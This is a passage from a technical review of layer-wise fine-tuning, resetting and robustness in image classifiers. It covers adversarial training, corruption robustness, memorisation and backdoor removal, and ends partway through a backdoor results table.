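Lee and colleagues also applied surgical fine-tuning to CLIP transformers, using tissue images from a new hospital and satellite images from Africa. They had 100 labelled images from the hospital and 62 from Africa, one for each class of satellite image.

| Part tuned | Hospital, SGD | Hospital, AdamW | Africa, SGD | Africa, AdamW | Africa, larger model, AdamW |
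|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 96.2% | 35.5% | 41.7% | 50.3% |
| Everything | 92.3% | 96.4% | 38.9% | 29.2% | 52.9% |
| First embedding layer | 95.6% | 96.9% | 36.0% | 41.8% | 50.1% |
| Last three blocks | 87.5% | 96.6% | 44.9% | 46.1% | 52.4% |
| Head | 90.1% | 96.7% | 36.9% | 42.6% | 52.3% |

With SGD, the pattern fits the theory. Hospitals differ in lighting and equipment, which is close to an input-level shift, while buildings in Africa differ in shape and spacing. With AdamW, the choice hardly mattered for the hospital images, and in the larger model, tuning everything worked as well as tuning any single part. The advantage of tuning a well-chosen part depends on the optimiser and the model as well as the shift.

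More recent studies mostly examine where pretrained transformers change, or what information can be extracted from them with a probe. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures how widely each of CLIP's twelve blocks spreads its attention over an image. The last six blocks accounted for a median of 93 per cent of the change in this spread during fine-tuning. This doesn't show that the late blocks were the right ones to train, since full fine-tuning can also change layers that would have been better kept frozen.

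*Fine Tuning without Catastrophic Forgetting via Selective Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) presents a method that learns during training where to add small trainable matrices to a frozen network. The method placed them mostly in the final layers of CLIP, but throughout DINO, a vision transformer trained on images without captions or labels. A rule for choosing layers in one pretrained model may therefore not work for another.

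*Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1). AstroVink* (2026) describes a search for galaxies whose gravity bends the light of objects behind them. To decide which of the model's twelve transformer blocks to freeze, the project probed each block and compared its outputs before and after fine-tuning. Probe accuracy stayed below 80 per cent through block 8 and passed 95 per cent in blocks 10 to 12, which also changed the most. The paper concludes that early blocks keep general features, but blocks 1 and 2 also changed substantially, and only blocks 3 to 9 stayed fairly stable.

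If the model stays frozen, the best layer to take features from also depends on the shift. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) finds that the final layers of pretrained vision transformers do worse when the new data differ from the pretraining data, while intermediate layers are more robust, much as Uselis and Oh found. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) repeats the probes after fine-tuning on the new data and finds that accuracy then rises steadily towards the last layers. Fine-tuning can therefore adapt late features that suit the new data badly, given enough labelled examples.

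## Adversarial examples and corruptions: training early or late layers

Lee and colleagues could adapt a network to noisy images because they had labelled examples of that noise. An attacker provides no such examples and can choose a different change for every image. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered very slightly to make a classifier answer wrongly. If $\hat y(x)$ is the class with the highest score for an image $x$, and $y$ is the correct class, the altered image $x + r$ satisfies

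$$\hat y(x+r) \neq y, \qquad \lVert r\rVert \le \epsilon .$$

A common limit is $\epsilon = 8/255$ for each pixel value, so no value may change by more than 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

Such small changes can matter because they add up. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of them, with weights of $+0.01$ or $-0.01$. Shifting every value by 8/255 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $3072 \times 0.01 \times 8/255 \approx 0.96$. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel and change the score by about 0.02.

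The simplest attack, FGSM, takes one step of size $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and returns to the permitted range after each one. Adversarial training uses such attacks during training:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert r\rVert \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+r),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximization looks for the permitted image change that gives the highest loss under the current weights, and a few steps of PGD approximate this change. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images.

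Results depend heavily on the strength of the attack. In *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019) attacked several VGG-16 networks with PGD, using full knowledge of their weights. An ordinary network classified none of the attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, while one trained on FGSM images classified 8.1 per cent correctly and one trained on PGD images 41.4 per cent. Nobody chooses corruptions such as blur and fog to fool the network, so robustness to them is an average over typical changes, while adversarial robustness concerns the worst change within the limit.

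### What a new head can repair

How much a new head can help depends on how far an attack can move the features. Suppose each feature is $+1$ for ducks and $-1$ for gulls, and an attack can shift feature $j$ by up to $\delta_j$. If the attack can shift all features at once, a head with weights $w_j$ may give a duck a score as low as

$$\sum_j \big(w_j - \delta_j\,\lvert w_j\rvert\big).$$

If every $\delta_j$ is 3, this sum is negative for any nonzero weights, so every head misclassifies some attacked ducks as gulls. If one feature has $\delta_j = 0.3$, a head that uses only that feature still gives attacked ducks a positive score. A new head can therefore help only if the extractor already computes some features that the attack moves by less than half the distance between the classes. Retraining several late layers allows more complicated boundaries, but they can't separate a duck from a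 gull if an attack has given them identical features.

An attacker may not even need to know the new head. Chin, Zhang and Marculescu (2020), in *Renofeation*, tested this on ResNet-18 networks that started from public ImageNet weights and then learned to classify dogs, birds, human actions, indoor scenes or flowers. They computed the attack from the public network alone:

$$\min_{r}\ \lVert h_{\text{public}}(x+r) - t\rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert r\rVert_\infty \le 0.4 .$$

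The target $t$ has 1,000 in its first entry and zeros elsewhere, so the attack pushes the first feature toward a very large value. If the head gives this feature any weight, it may then outweigh all the others.

When only the new head was trained, the attack made the network misclassify 86 to 96 per cent of the images it had previously classified correctly. When all layers were fine-tuned, the figure ranged from 14 per cent on flowers to 89 per cent on dogs. For networks trained from random weights, it was 3 to 7 per cent, but these networks were usually less accurate on unaltered images. The attack's limit of 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, is nearly thirteen times 8/255, so these results do not show the effect of barely visible changes.

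### Retraining part of a network on attacked images

Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, tested which layers need adversarial training. They divided VGG and ResNet networks into six modules at the points where the feature maps shrink. After training a whole network on either ordinary or attacked images, they re-initialised the modules before or after a chosen cut, froze the rest, and retrained the re-initialised part on the other kind of image. They plot the accuracies rather than listing them, but the pattern on CIFAR-10 was clear:

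| First training | Retrained part | Images for retraining | Robustness afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Early modules | Attacked | Most of the gain |
| Ordinary | Late modules only | Attacked | Little gain |
| Adversarial | First two modules | Ordinary | Lost |
| Adversarial | Late modules only | Ordinary | Kept |

Retraining the first two modules on ordinary images removed the robustness but hardly changed accuracy on unaltered images. In a finer test on ResNet-18, the first layer brought the largest gain, and the gains levelled off after the first seven layers, but no single layer accounted for most of the effect. Siddiqui and Breuel also tried every combination of modules, in case robustness needed a mix of early and late ones, but only the early modules proved essential.

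To explain the pattern, they compared the features of ordinary and attacked images at several depths, using two-dimensional maps that place similar feature vectors close together. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the two sets of features already differed after the first block and hardly overlapped after the fourth. Attacked images therefore produced unfamiliar features that the later layers had not been trained to handle, rather than simply taking on the usual features of another class. Adversarial training brought the two sets close together at every depth.

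One likely reason late layers cannot just learn the unfamiliar features is that the attacker adapts to the retraining. Siddiqui and Breuel attacked the finished network, so the attack could exploit any weakness remaining in its new late layers. Early layers that limit how far the features move make such weaknesses harder to exploit.

They also repeated the reset test of Zhang and colleagues on attacked images. Resetting an early layer of an ordinary ResNet-50 tended to increase its accuracy under attack, which they take as further evidence that training makes early layers vulnerable. But part of such an increase can be trivial, because a network that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label is right 10 per cent of the time with or without an attack, while PGD can reduce an ordinary network's accuracy to zero.

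The later modules mattered more on larger images. Siddiqui and Breuel first saw this on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with about 9,500 training images. They suggest that objects fill a larger area in larger images, so a network must combine information from more of the image. On the full ImageNet, the third, fourth and fifth of the six modules also contributed strongly to robustness. They attribute this to the first modules having too few of the network's weights to provide robustness by themselves.

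Other differences between the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet experiments could also have moved the cut. For ImageNet, they tested only ResNet-50, halved the perturbation limit to 4/255, and trained on a one-step attack with a random start instead of seven-step PGD. The ImageNet retraining also used no unaltered images, while half the images in the CIFAR-10 retraining were unaltered. Their conclusion that retraining the early layers is necessary and sufficient fits the CIFAR-10 results better than the ImageNet results.

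They tested with PGD, using 200 steps from one starting point. This attack is fairly demanding, but they acknowledge that stronger ones exist, such as AutoAttack, which combines several methods. They wanted to compare layers, and a stronger attack would probably lower the accuracies more than it would change the layers' ranking.

### Noise inside the network and repairs to single layers

Liu and colleagues perturbed the outputs of hidden layers during training. If $z_m$ is the output of layer $m$, the next layer receives $z_m + r_m$, where $r_m$ is a small change that increases the loss. Computing $r_m$ takes little extra work, because ordinary training already calculates the gradient at every layer.

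In VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, disturbing the first four layers gave the best robustness, and disturbing more layers reduced it. When the researchers disturbed one layer at a time, deeper layers gave less benefit. They explain this with a bound on how much the disturbances can change the scores. In this bound, noise from an early layer passes through every later weight matrix. If twelve layers each enlarge a change by a factor of 1.5, for example, the change grows about 130-fold.

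But all the layers were still training, and noise added near the input also changes what the later layers receive, so the experiment shows where noise is most useful but not which layers' weights have to change. In a more direct test, Liu and colleagues took the trained network and replaced the stored averages and variances of one batch-normalisation layer at a time with those of an ordinary network. This did more harm in early layers than in late ones.

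These comparisons used only FGSM, which is a weak test. Under PGD, the method reached 28.9 per cent, compared with 41.4 per cent for ordinary PGD training. It did better than PGD training on corrupted images and on unaltered ones (91.7 per cent against 83.1). The method may therefore be more useful against common corruptions than against a determined attacker.

In *DeepProv*, Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues (2025) changed the outputs of selected units while the network was running, without changing its weights. They zeroed units that responded only to attacked inputs and moved others towards their typical values for ordinary inputs. The table shows accuracy on attacked inputs after repairs to one layer or to all of them. The attack on the two image networks was PGD.

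| Network | No repair | First layer | Best other layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 3.5% | 65.8% | 11.7% | 73.8% |
| Malware (Ember) | 0.05% | 77.2% | 57.2% | 84.3% |
| Malware (Cuckoo) | 52.6% | 87.9% | 57.6% | 87.9% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 7.2% | 11.1% | 60.7% | 63.3% |

Ben Hmida and colleagues conclude that early layers contribute most of the improvement. This holds for the three smaller networks but not for ResNet-18. In that network, the fourth of seven layers was best against PGD, and the first layer was not the best against any of the six attacks. ResNet-18 also needed a separate detector to limit the repair to inputs that looked attacked.

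The image attacks were varied and allowed changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly ten times 8/255. In the malware attacks, the attacker knew which properties of a program the detectors examined but not the networks themselves. Repairs transferred unevenly between attacks. A digit network repaired with examples from the Square attack reached 58.3 per cent against Square but only 5.9 per cent against PGD. An attacker who knows about both the repair and the detector could design attacks to get past them.

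### A new head on robust features

Replacing the head can harm robustness much less if the feature extractor is already robust. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues, 2019) started with wide residual networks adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It re-initialised the last layer, then the last two, and so on up to the whole network, each time retraining the reset layers on ordinary images.

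The networks stayed robust when Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the deepest block or blocks. Retraining only the head and the last batch-normalisation block made them slightly more robust. When more blocks were retrained, accuracy and robustness dropped sharply, according to the survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020). This agrees with what Siddiqui and Breuel found when they retrained late modules of robust networks on ordinary images.

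The approach also worked across datasets. Shafahi and colleagues took a robust ImageNet network, trained a new last layer for CIFAR, and obtained an accurate and robust classifier without adversarial training on CIFAR. When they fine-tuned all the layers instead, the network could lose its robust features. Methods designed to stop networks from forgetting earlier tasks helped preserve these features.

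However, training a new head on ordinary images does not favor stable features. In the example above, a feature with $\delta_j = 3$ is as good as one with $\delta_j = 0.3$ until someone attacks. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) reports that retraining only the head of real networks on ordinary images increased accuracy on such images but reduced robustness by even more. Because features differ in robustness, the result depends on how the head combines them, so the slight gain in robustness that Shafahi and colleagues saw is not guaranteed.

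In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) took robust CIFAR-10 networks, gave the last layer random weights, and trained only that layer for up to 20 epochs, using attacked images as well. For comparison, they added a little noise to all the weights and trained every layer. The table shows the range of accuracy across four training settings under 20-step PGD with a limit of 8/255. The first network was trained with TRADES, a version of adversarial training that also penalises differences between the predictions for an image and its altered copy.

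| Data behind the original network | Original | New head only | All layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only (TRADES) | 57.1% | 52.8–54.3% | 57.6–60.0% |
| Additional real images | 66.4% | 63.6–64.8% | 50.1–63.4% |
| 20 million synthetic images, network 1 | 70.9% | 68.3–70.3% | 31.1–66.6% |
| 20 million synthetic images, network 2 | 70.6% | 68.6–69.2% | 35.4–62.6% |

The new heads kept 93 to 99 per cent of the original robust accuracy but never improved on it. Training all layers improved the TRADES network and damaged the other three, especially at the higher learning rate. The fine-tuning used only 40,000 CIFAR-10 images, so it may have overwritten robust features that those three networks had learned from much more data.

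Bai and colleagues mainly wanted to defend against an attacker who can divide a total perturbation budget unevenly between images. With four images and a root-mean-square limit of 8/255, for example, the attacker could leave three unchanged and change the fourth by 16/255. Under this attack, a new head raised the accuracy of the two networks trained on synthetic images from 53.2 to as much as 58.0 per cent and from 52.1 to as much as 55.9 per cent. For the TRADES network, even the best new head reduced accuracy, from 43.0 to 41.8 per cent. A new head can therefore help robust features withstand a related attack, but only in some networks.

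Keeping the whole extractor fixed can also be too restrictive when the new task differs a lot from the old one. *CARTL*, a later method, lets several late layers change. It first trains the source network to keep the features of an image and its attacked copy close together. It then constrains the layers trained on the new task so that they do not enlarge the remaining differences.

### Robustness to corruptions that fades during training

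The robust features discussed so far all came from adversarial training or a related method. According to *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), standard training also produces shallow layers (the first part of the network) that are relatively robust to corruptions, but only for a while.

They first fitted linear probes to several layers of ResNet-50 and compared accuracy on clean and corrupted images. Popular methods such as AugMix, which trains on mixtures of altered images, greatly reduced the accuracy gap in the deep layers but hardly changed it in the first and tenth layers. The researchers then measured how similar a ResNet-18's features were for clean and corrupted versions of the same images throughout training. In the shallow layers, the similarity was highest early in training and then declined, especially for severe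 corruptions. The deeper layers showed no steady decline. A related effect occurs in adversarial training, where robustness can peak and then fall.

Yang and colleagues also took shallow layers from different epochs, froze them, and retrained the rest of the network. With shallow layers from early epochs, the loss rose less steeply when they disturbed the input. This suggested two ways to preserve the early state:

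- Early-Phase Stabilization stops training the shallow layers after a chosen epoch, while the deeper layers continue.
- Asymmetric Weight Reversion saves the shallow weights early in training and restores them at a later epoch. The shallow layers then continue at a much lower learning rate, while the deeper ones adjust to them.

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had an accuracy of 39.2 per cent on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C. Early freezing raised this to 42.5 per cent, and reversion raised it to 43.1. Reversion with a stronger training recipe reached 46.5 per cent, but the baseline did not use that recipe, so reversion does not explain the whole gain. On a 100-class subset, both methods also helped smaller convolutional networks and several newer designs, though by widely varying amounts.

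The methods often reduced accuracy on clean images. When Yang and colleagues combined them with CutMix, which trains on images pasted together from two others, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet fell from 76.9 per cent to 74.3 with freezing and 74.4 with reversion. With AugMix, freezing did not reduce accuracy, but reversion lowered it by 2 points. All these tests used corruptions, so they don't show whether early shallow layers also resist adversarial attacks.

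The reason for these gains is less certain than the gains themselves. Yang and colleagues tested ResNet-18 on the 100-class subset, freezing the shallow layers at different epochs from 0 to 40. Robustness declined slightly as they froze later, but every choice beat standard training, even epoch 0, which leaves the shallow layers at their random starting values. Reversion also helped when the restored weights came from epoch 0. Much of the benefit may therefore come from preventing the shallow layers from fitting the clean training images too closely, rather than from robust features that they learn in the first epochs.

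## Resetting upper layers repeatedly during training

Yang and colleagues improved robustness by limiting updates to the lower layers while the upper ones kept learning. Other methods instead reset some of the upper layers' weights to new random values at intervals during training, and keep what the lower layers have learned. The assumption is that the lower layers hold general features while the upper ones have fitted peculiarities of the training set.

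Alabdulmohsin, Maennel and Keysers (2021), in *The Impact of Reinitialization on Generalization in Convolutional Neural Networks*, write every such reset as

$$\mathbf{w} \leftarrow (1-\mathbf{s})\odot\mathbf{w} + \mathbf{s}\odot\boldsymbol{\eta},$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ lists all the network's weights, $\mathbf{s}$ has a one for each weight to reset and a zero for each weight to keep, $\boldsymbol{\eta}$ contains new random values, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The methods differ in which weights they reset and in how they train afterwards.

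### A new last layer during fine-tuning

*RIFLE* (2020) applies the idea to fine-tuning a network for a new task. It periodically resets the last layer to new random weights, then continues training all the layers.

Resetting the upper layers is meant to send larger gradients to the layers below. Late in fine-tuning, the network fits its training images confidently, so the signal $W^{\top}(y-q)$ is close to zero and the features hardly change. If there are ten classes and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.99, that class's entry in $y-q$ is 0.01. A new head with small random weights gives each class a probability of about 0.1, which raises the entry to 0.9, so the lower layers again receive a substantial signal from the same images and labels.

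According to *RIFLE*, the resets meaningfully change layers far from the output and improve low-level features. They also significantly raised accuracy on a wide range of datasets when added to fine-tuning methods that already used a penalty to limit overfitting. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, helped less.

A large gradient isn't always useful, since Kumar and colleagues showed that a random head can distort good features. But they found the harm mainly on shifted data, while *RIFLE* measures accuracy on the new task. Large gradients from a random head could therefore improve accuracy on the new task but reduce it on shifted data.

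### Moving up block by block

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues reset more than the head, and train from random weights instead of fine-tuning. They divide a convolutional network into $K$ blocks and work upwards. After an initial round of training, each further round has four steps:

1. Rescale the weights of blocks 1 to $k$ so that their overall size is the same as before training.
2. Measure the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of block $k$'s outputs on a sample of images, and insert a fixed step after the block that computes $(x-\mu)/\sigma$.
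3. Give all layers above block $k$ fresh random weights.
4. Train the whole network until it converges.

They do this once or several times for each block before moving to the next. The lowest block keeps what it learns in every round, while the head is reset each time. VGG16 has 13 blocks, so one round per block requires training 13 times.

A small artificial task shows the kind of overfitting that resets can reduce. Each input has 128 numbers, of which the first three are $+1$ or $-1$ and encode one of eight classes. The other 125 are random noise. A network with two hidden layers fitted all 256 training examples but classified only 50.7 per cent of new ones correctly. Layerwise resetting raised this to 72.3 per cent with the same data and number of training steps. Resetting a random subset of weights throughout the network gave 72.9 per cent, so concentrating the resets on the upper layers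 gave no benefit on this task.

In a harder version of the task, where the three useful numbers were half as large, a penalty on large weights removed most of the advantage of resetting. With the penalty that worked best for ordinary training, accuracy was 77 per cent without resets and 79 per cent with them. Periodic rescaling without resets reached 89 per cent at a smaller penalty, while layerwise resetting never exceeded 86 per cent.

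The main experiments covered twelve image datasets and four architectures. The table shows Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' test accuracies on photographs of 196 car models (8,144 training images) and on CIFAR-10 (50,000 training images).

| Data and network | No resets | Random fifth of weights reset | Fully connected layers reset | Layerwise resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, VGG16 | 11.7% | 10.7% | 43.6% | 22.4% |
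| Cars, MobileNet | 6.9% | 16.2% | 13.8% | 44.0% |
| Cars, ResNet-50 | 21.8% | 42.5% | 36.7% | 43.6% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 84.7% | 86.8% | 85.0% | 88.9% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 86.4% | 86.6% | 86.3% | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 87.4% | 87.5% | 89.2% | 89.1% |

The gains were very large on the small car dataset and at most about 4 points on CIFAR-10. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that resets do not seem to help with large datasets. They used the same training settings for every combination, which left some starting accuracies very low. Better settings might have produced part of the improvement without resets, although layerwise resetting also performed best when they varied the settings for VGG16 and MobileNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

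Resetting the fully connected layers is similar to *RIFLE*, but without a pretrained network. In VGG16, this resets two hidden layers as well as the head, so its success on the cars dataset is not evidence that resetting the head alone would work. Layerwise resetting did better overall than resetting the fully connected layers, but the difference was statistically significant only for MobileNet.

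To find out which steps matter, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained VGG16 on CIFAR-100 without momentum, which lowered the starting accuracy to about 34 per cent. Rescaling and normalisation without resets did not change it, but adding resets raised it to about 42 per cent. Without the normalisation step, accuracy fell to 24 per cent. When they froze the kept blocks, after about five rounds the network could no longer fit even its training images. They attribute this to the co-adaptation that Yosinski and colleagues found, and therefore train the kept blocks along with the new layers.

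The final networks classified their training images with a larger margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class, and small random changes to their weights did less harm. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues suggest that the method also favours general rules in the lower layers over memorised exceptions in the upper ones. But resetting a random fifth of the weights helped ResNet-50 almost as much on the car images, so some of the benefit may have little to do with depth.

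### Training features to suit a new head

When a network moves to new classes, its old head becomes useless and a random one replaces it. In *Reset It and Forget It*, Frati, Traft and colleagues (2023) prepare the features for this by repeatedly resetting the head to random weights during the original training, a method they call zapping.

Frati and colleagues' main procedure picks one class at a time, for example ducks. It gives the head's duck row fresh random weights, then updates all layers on several duck images, one image at a time. It then does an ordinary update on a batch that mixes these ducks with images from all classes, so that the network does not forget the others. It then repeats these steps for another class. Because every new row is different, features that suit only one row are of little lasting use. Their explanation is that the network learns features that a new head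 can adapt to quickly.

A more compute-intensive version uses meta-learning. It computes the loss on the mixed batch after the single-image updates, but uses that loss to improve the weights from before those updates. This requires differentiating through the updates. Frati and colleagues also tried resets during ordinary training on random batches.

They tested the features on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, and Mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 100 classes. After training on some of the classes, they replaced the head and fine-tuned all layers on 15 to 30 images of each new class. The table gives accuracy on other images of the new classes.

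| Original training | Omniglot, no resets | Omniglot, resets | Mini-ImageNet, no resets | Mini-ImageNet, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random batches | 69.0% | 78.4% | 34.4% | 36.5% |
| Single class, then mixed batch | 69.6% | 78.5% | 32.5% | 37.6% |
| Same, with meta-learning | 68.7% | 77.8% | 34.6% | 36.7% |

Resets added 8 to 10 points on Omniglot and 2 to 5 on Mini-ImageNet, and meta-learning added little beyond that. Accuracy on the original classes predicted these results poorly. With meta-learning on Mini-ImageNet, resets reduced that accuracy from 45.1 to 17.1 per cent, yet the features transferred slightly better.

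In a harder test, the network saw 600 new Omniglot characters in sequence, with 15 images of each, and never returned to earlier ones. Afterwards, the best network trained with resets classified 40.3 per cent of new images correctly, compared with 28.5 per cent for the best network trained without them. On Mini-ImageNet, resets during ordinary batch training gave only a temporary advantage in this kind of test. All the networks were small, and Frati and colleagues do not establish how the benefit scales to larger ones.

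Zapping trains features to work with an unfitted head, unlike Kumar and colleagues' LP-FT. The zapping results concern transfer to new classes, so they don't show whether zapping would also prevent the loss of accuracy on shifted data.

### Forgetting and relearning under attack

Adversarial training is subject to robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images peaks and then falls while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. The drop is $a_{\text{best}}-a_{\text{last}}$, where $a_{\text{best}}$ is the highest robust test accuracy during training and $a_{\text{last}}$ is the robust test accuracy at the end.

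Ramkumar, Zonooz and Arani (2024), in *The Effectiveness of Random Forgetting for Robust Generalization*, measured robust test accuracy in an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10. It peaked at 52.3 per cent and ended at 44.4, although the network by then classified about 92 per cent of the attacked training images correctly. Stopping training at the peak avoids the decline but doesn't raise accuracy above 52.3 per cent.

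Their method trains normally for the first 105 of 200 epochs. It then resets a random 3.5 per cent of the weights in the last two of the network's four blocks every five epochs, and trains all layers between resets. It also keeps a second copy of the network, with weights $\phi$, which it never trains directly. Before each reset, the copy moves slightly towards the current weights $\theta$:

$$\phi \leftarrow \alpha\phi + (1-\alpha)\theta.$$

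During relearning, an additional loss penalises differences between the predictions of the two networks on both ordinary and attacked images. The averaged copy makes the final classifications. The published settings leave the update frequency unclear. With $\alpha = 0.999$ and one update every five epochs, the copy would keep about 98 per cent of its initial weights, so the actual updates were presumably more frequent.

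Ramkumar and colleagues added the components one at a time:

| Training | PGD, best epoch | PGD, last epoch | AutoAttack, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 52.3% | 44.4% | 42.6% |
| With resets | 52.3% | 48.9% | 44.6% |
| With resets and averaged copy | 55.4% | 52.8% | 49.3% |
| With the additional loss as well | 56.7% | 56.5% | 51.3% |

Resets alone recovered 4.4 of the 7.9 points lost under PGD, but did not raise the peak. Most of the final improvement required the other two components. Averaging alone was not enough either: a comparison network that used it without resets ended at 43.8 per cent under AutoAttack. Resets and averaging seem to work better together than separately. The full method lowered accuracy on attacked training images from 92 to 69 per cent, but did better on new images.

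Ramkumar and colleagues chose which layers to reset based partly on an experiment in which they reset half the weights in one part of the network at a time. Resetting weights in the early blocks often lowered robust test accuracy and left a large gap between training and test accuracy. Resetting them in the third or fourth block held down training accuracy and narrowed the gap. This agrees with Siddiqui and Breuel's finding on CIFAR-10 that robustness depends mainly on early layers.

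However, the blocks differ in size as well as depth. In a standard 18-layer residual network, the fourth block holds about three quarters of all weights and the first only about one per cent. Resetting half of a block therefore affects far more weights in the fourth block than in the first. Separating the effect of depth from that of capacity would require resetting equal numbers of weights or using blocks of equal size.

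### Do late layers memorise?

Ramkumar and colleagues chose to reset late layers because they expected those layers to memorise the training data, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues started from a similar belief. Researchers usually test this belief by giving some training images wrong labels. If one particular duck is labelled "gull", no general rule predicts that label, so a network that gives this answer must have memorised it.

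Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, found memorisation in the late layers. They shuffled the labels of some CIFAR-100 images, trained VGG-16 until it fitted nearly all of them, and measured the manifold capacity of each layer's outputs. Manifold capacity is the largest number of classes per feature for which a linear boundary can usually separate two groups when each class is assigned to one of them at random. They computed it twice for the mislabelled images, once with the images sorted into classes by their true labels and once by their shuffled labels.

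At the epoch with the best test accuracy, deeper layers increasingly grouped even the mislabelled images by true class. By the end of training, the late layers grouped them by the shuffled labels instead. The early layers had barely changed, so they still represented a mislabelled duck much like other ducks.

Stephenson and colleagues then restored one layer at a time to its weights from an earlier epoch, which they call rewinding. Rewinding only the last convolutional layer brought test accuracy back to over 90 per cent of its earlier peak. The three fully connected layers above it, including the head, kept their final weights. The result therefore supports the idea that late layers play a role in memorisation, but doesn't show that memorisation happens in the head.

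Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, reached a different conclusion with residual networks and a vision transformer. They gave 10 per cent of the training images wrong labels. These images contributed about as much to the gradients as all the correctly labelled ones together, but their contribution was not notably larger in any particular layer.

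Rewinding any one of the final layers to its earlier weights had little effect on whether the network reproduced the wrong labels. This held even for weights from before epoch 30, when the whole network still reproduced under 20 per cent of those labels. The layers where rewinding had the most effect varied between architectures, but were similar for correctly labelled and mislabelled images.

Maini and colleagues also reset one layer to its initial values, froze the others and retrained that layer on only the correctly labelled images. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, so the other layers must have retained the information needed to do this. A failure to recover the wrong labels would be harder to interpret, because retraining might have reached a different solution.

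They also switched off individual units (whole channels in convolutional layers) until the network's prediction for an image changed. This took 5.1 units on average for mislabelled images and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones, so memorisation was concentrated in few units, though the units were scattered over many layers.

The two findings may both be right, because the rewinding experiments measured different things. Stephenson and colleagues measured accuracy on new images with true labels, while Maini and colleagues measured how many wrong training labels the network reproduced. A network could regain accuracy on new images of ducks and still classify the one mislabelled training duck as a gull.

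Looking at a layer's outputs can also give a different answer from removing its units. Suppose an early layer gives the mislabelled duck a value of 10 on a duck feature and 0.1 on a feature for an unusual reflection in that photograph, so it still groups the image with other ducks. If a late layer multiplies the reflection value by 200, the reflection outweighs the duck feature and the network answers "gull". The image's grouping changes only in the late layer, but switching off the early reflection feature would also undo the change.

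One useful experiment would be to rewind each layer of the same network and measure both outcomes, along with how often the network then gives mislabelled images their true labels. Another would be to reset all the late layers together and retrain them on correctly labelled images, since other layers can compensate when only one is reset. Both experiments should vary the share of wrong labels and the length of training. Stephenson and colleagues trained for up to 1,000 epochs without weight decay, while Maini and colleagues trained for 50.

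The review *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) infers that memorisation occurs in the last layer or the final few. Another review, *SoK* (2023), concludes that memorisation can be localised but finds no consensus on the details. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) tested twelve language classification tasks and found that where memorisation occurs depends on the task.

If the lower layers hold part of what a network has memorised, resetting the upper layers may not remove it, because the new layers can learn to use it again. Better test accuracy after a reset is therefore weak evidence that the reset layers had stored the memorised examples. For resets to work, useful general features must survive in the lower layers. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) supports the idea that such features can survive memorisation. It reports that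 the layer outputs of networks that have memorised shuffled labels can still be used to predict the true labels of new images well, without changing the networks' weights.

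## Backdoors and forgotten classes: what remains when only the last layer changes

Information that survives in the lower layers is a particular problem when trying to remove a backdoor, or the ability to recognise a class, from a trained network. Changing only the last layer can correct the network's answers while leaving the features that caused the original answers in place.

### Removing a backdoor with clean images

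A network with a backdoor classifies ordinary images correctly but gives one fixed answer whenever an image contains a certain trigger, such as a small patch in a corner. Tests on ordinary images therefore do not reveal the backdoor. Usually, someone has added the trigger to some of the training images, and the share of images altered this way is called the poisoning rate.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, tried to remove backdoors from a ResNet-18 by training it further on 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. They measured accuracy on clean images and the attack success rate, which is the share of images with the trigger that the network assigns to the attacker's class. They compared four methods:

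- training the existing head with the features frozen
- training all layers from their existing weights
- giving the head fresh random weights, freezing it, and training only the features
- giving the head fresh random weights and training all layers

The first two methods worked at high poisoning rates (10 per cent or more for three of the attacks and 5 per cent for the fourth). Training only the existing head brought attack success below 5 per cent for every attack and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.5 points. Training all layers also worked, but was slightly worse on both measures.

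At low poisoning rates, the same two methods failed. The table shows attack success when 1 per cent of the training images were poisoned, and then the averages over the 1 and 0.5 per cent rates. BadNet adds a checkerboard patch, Blended mixes a faint cartoon into the whole image, and SSBA uses an invisible pattern that differs between images. The label-consistent attack leaves all labels correct.

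| Attack | No defence | Existing head only | All layers, existing head | New head frozen, features trained | New head, all layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
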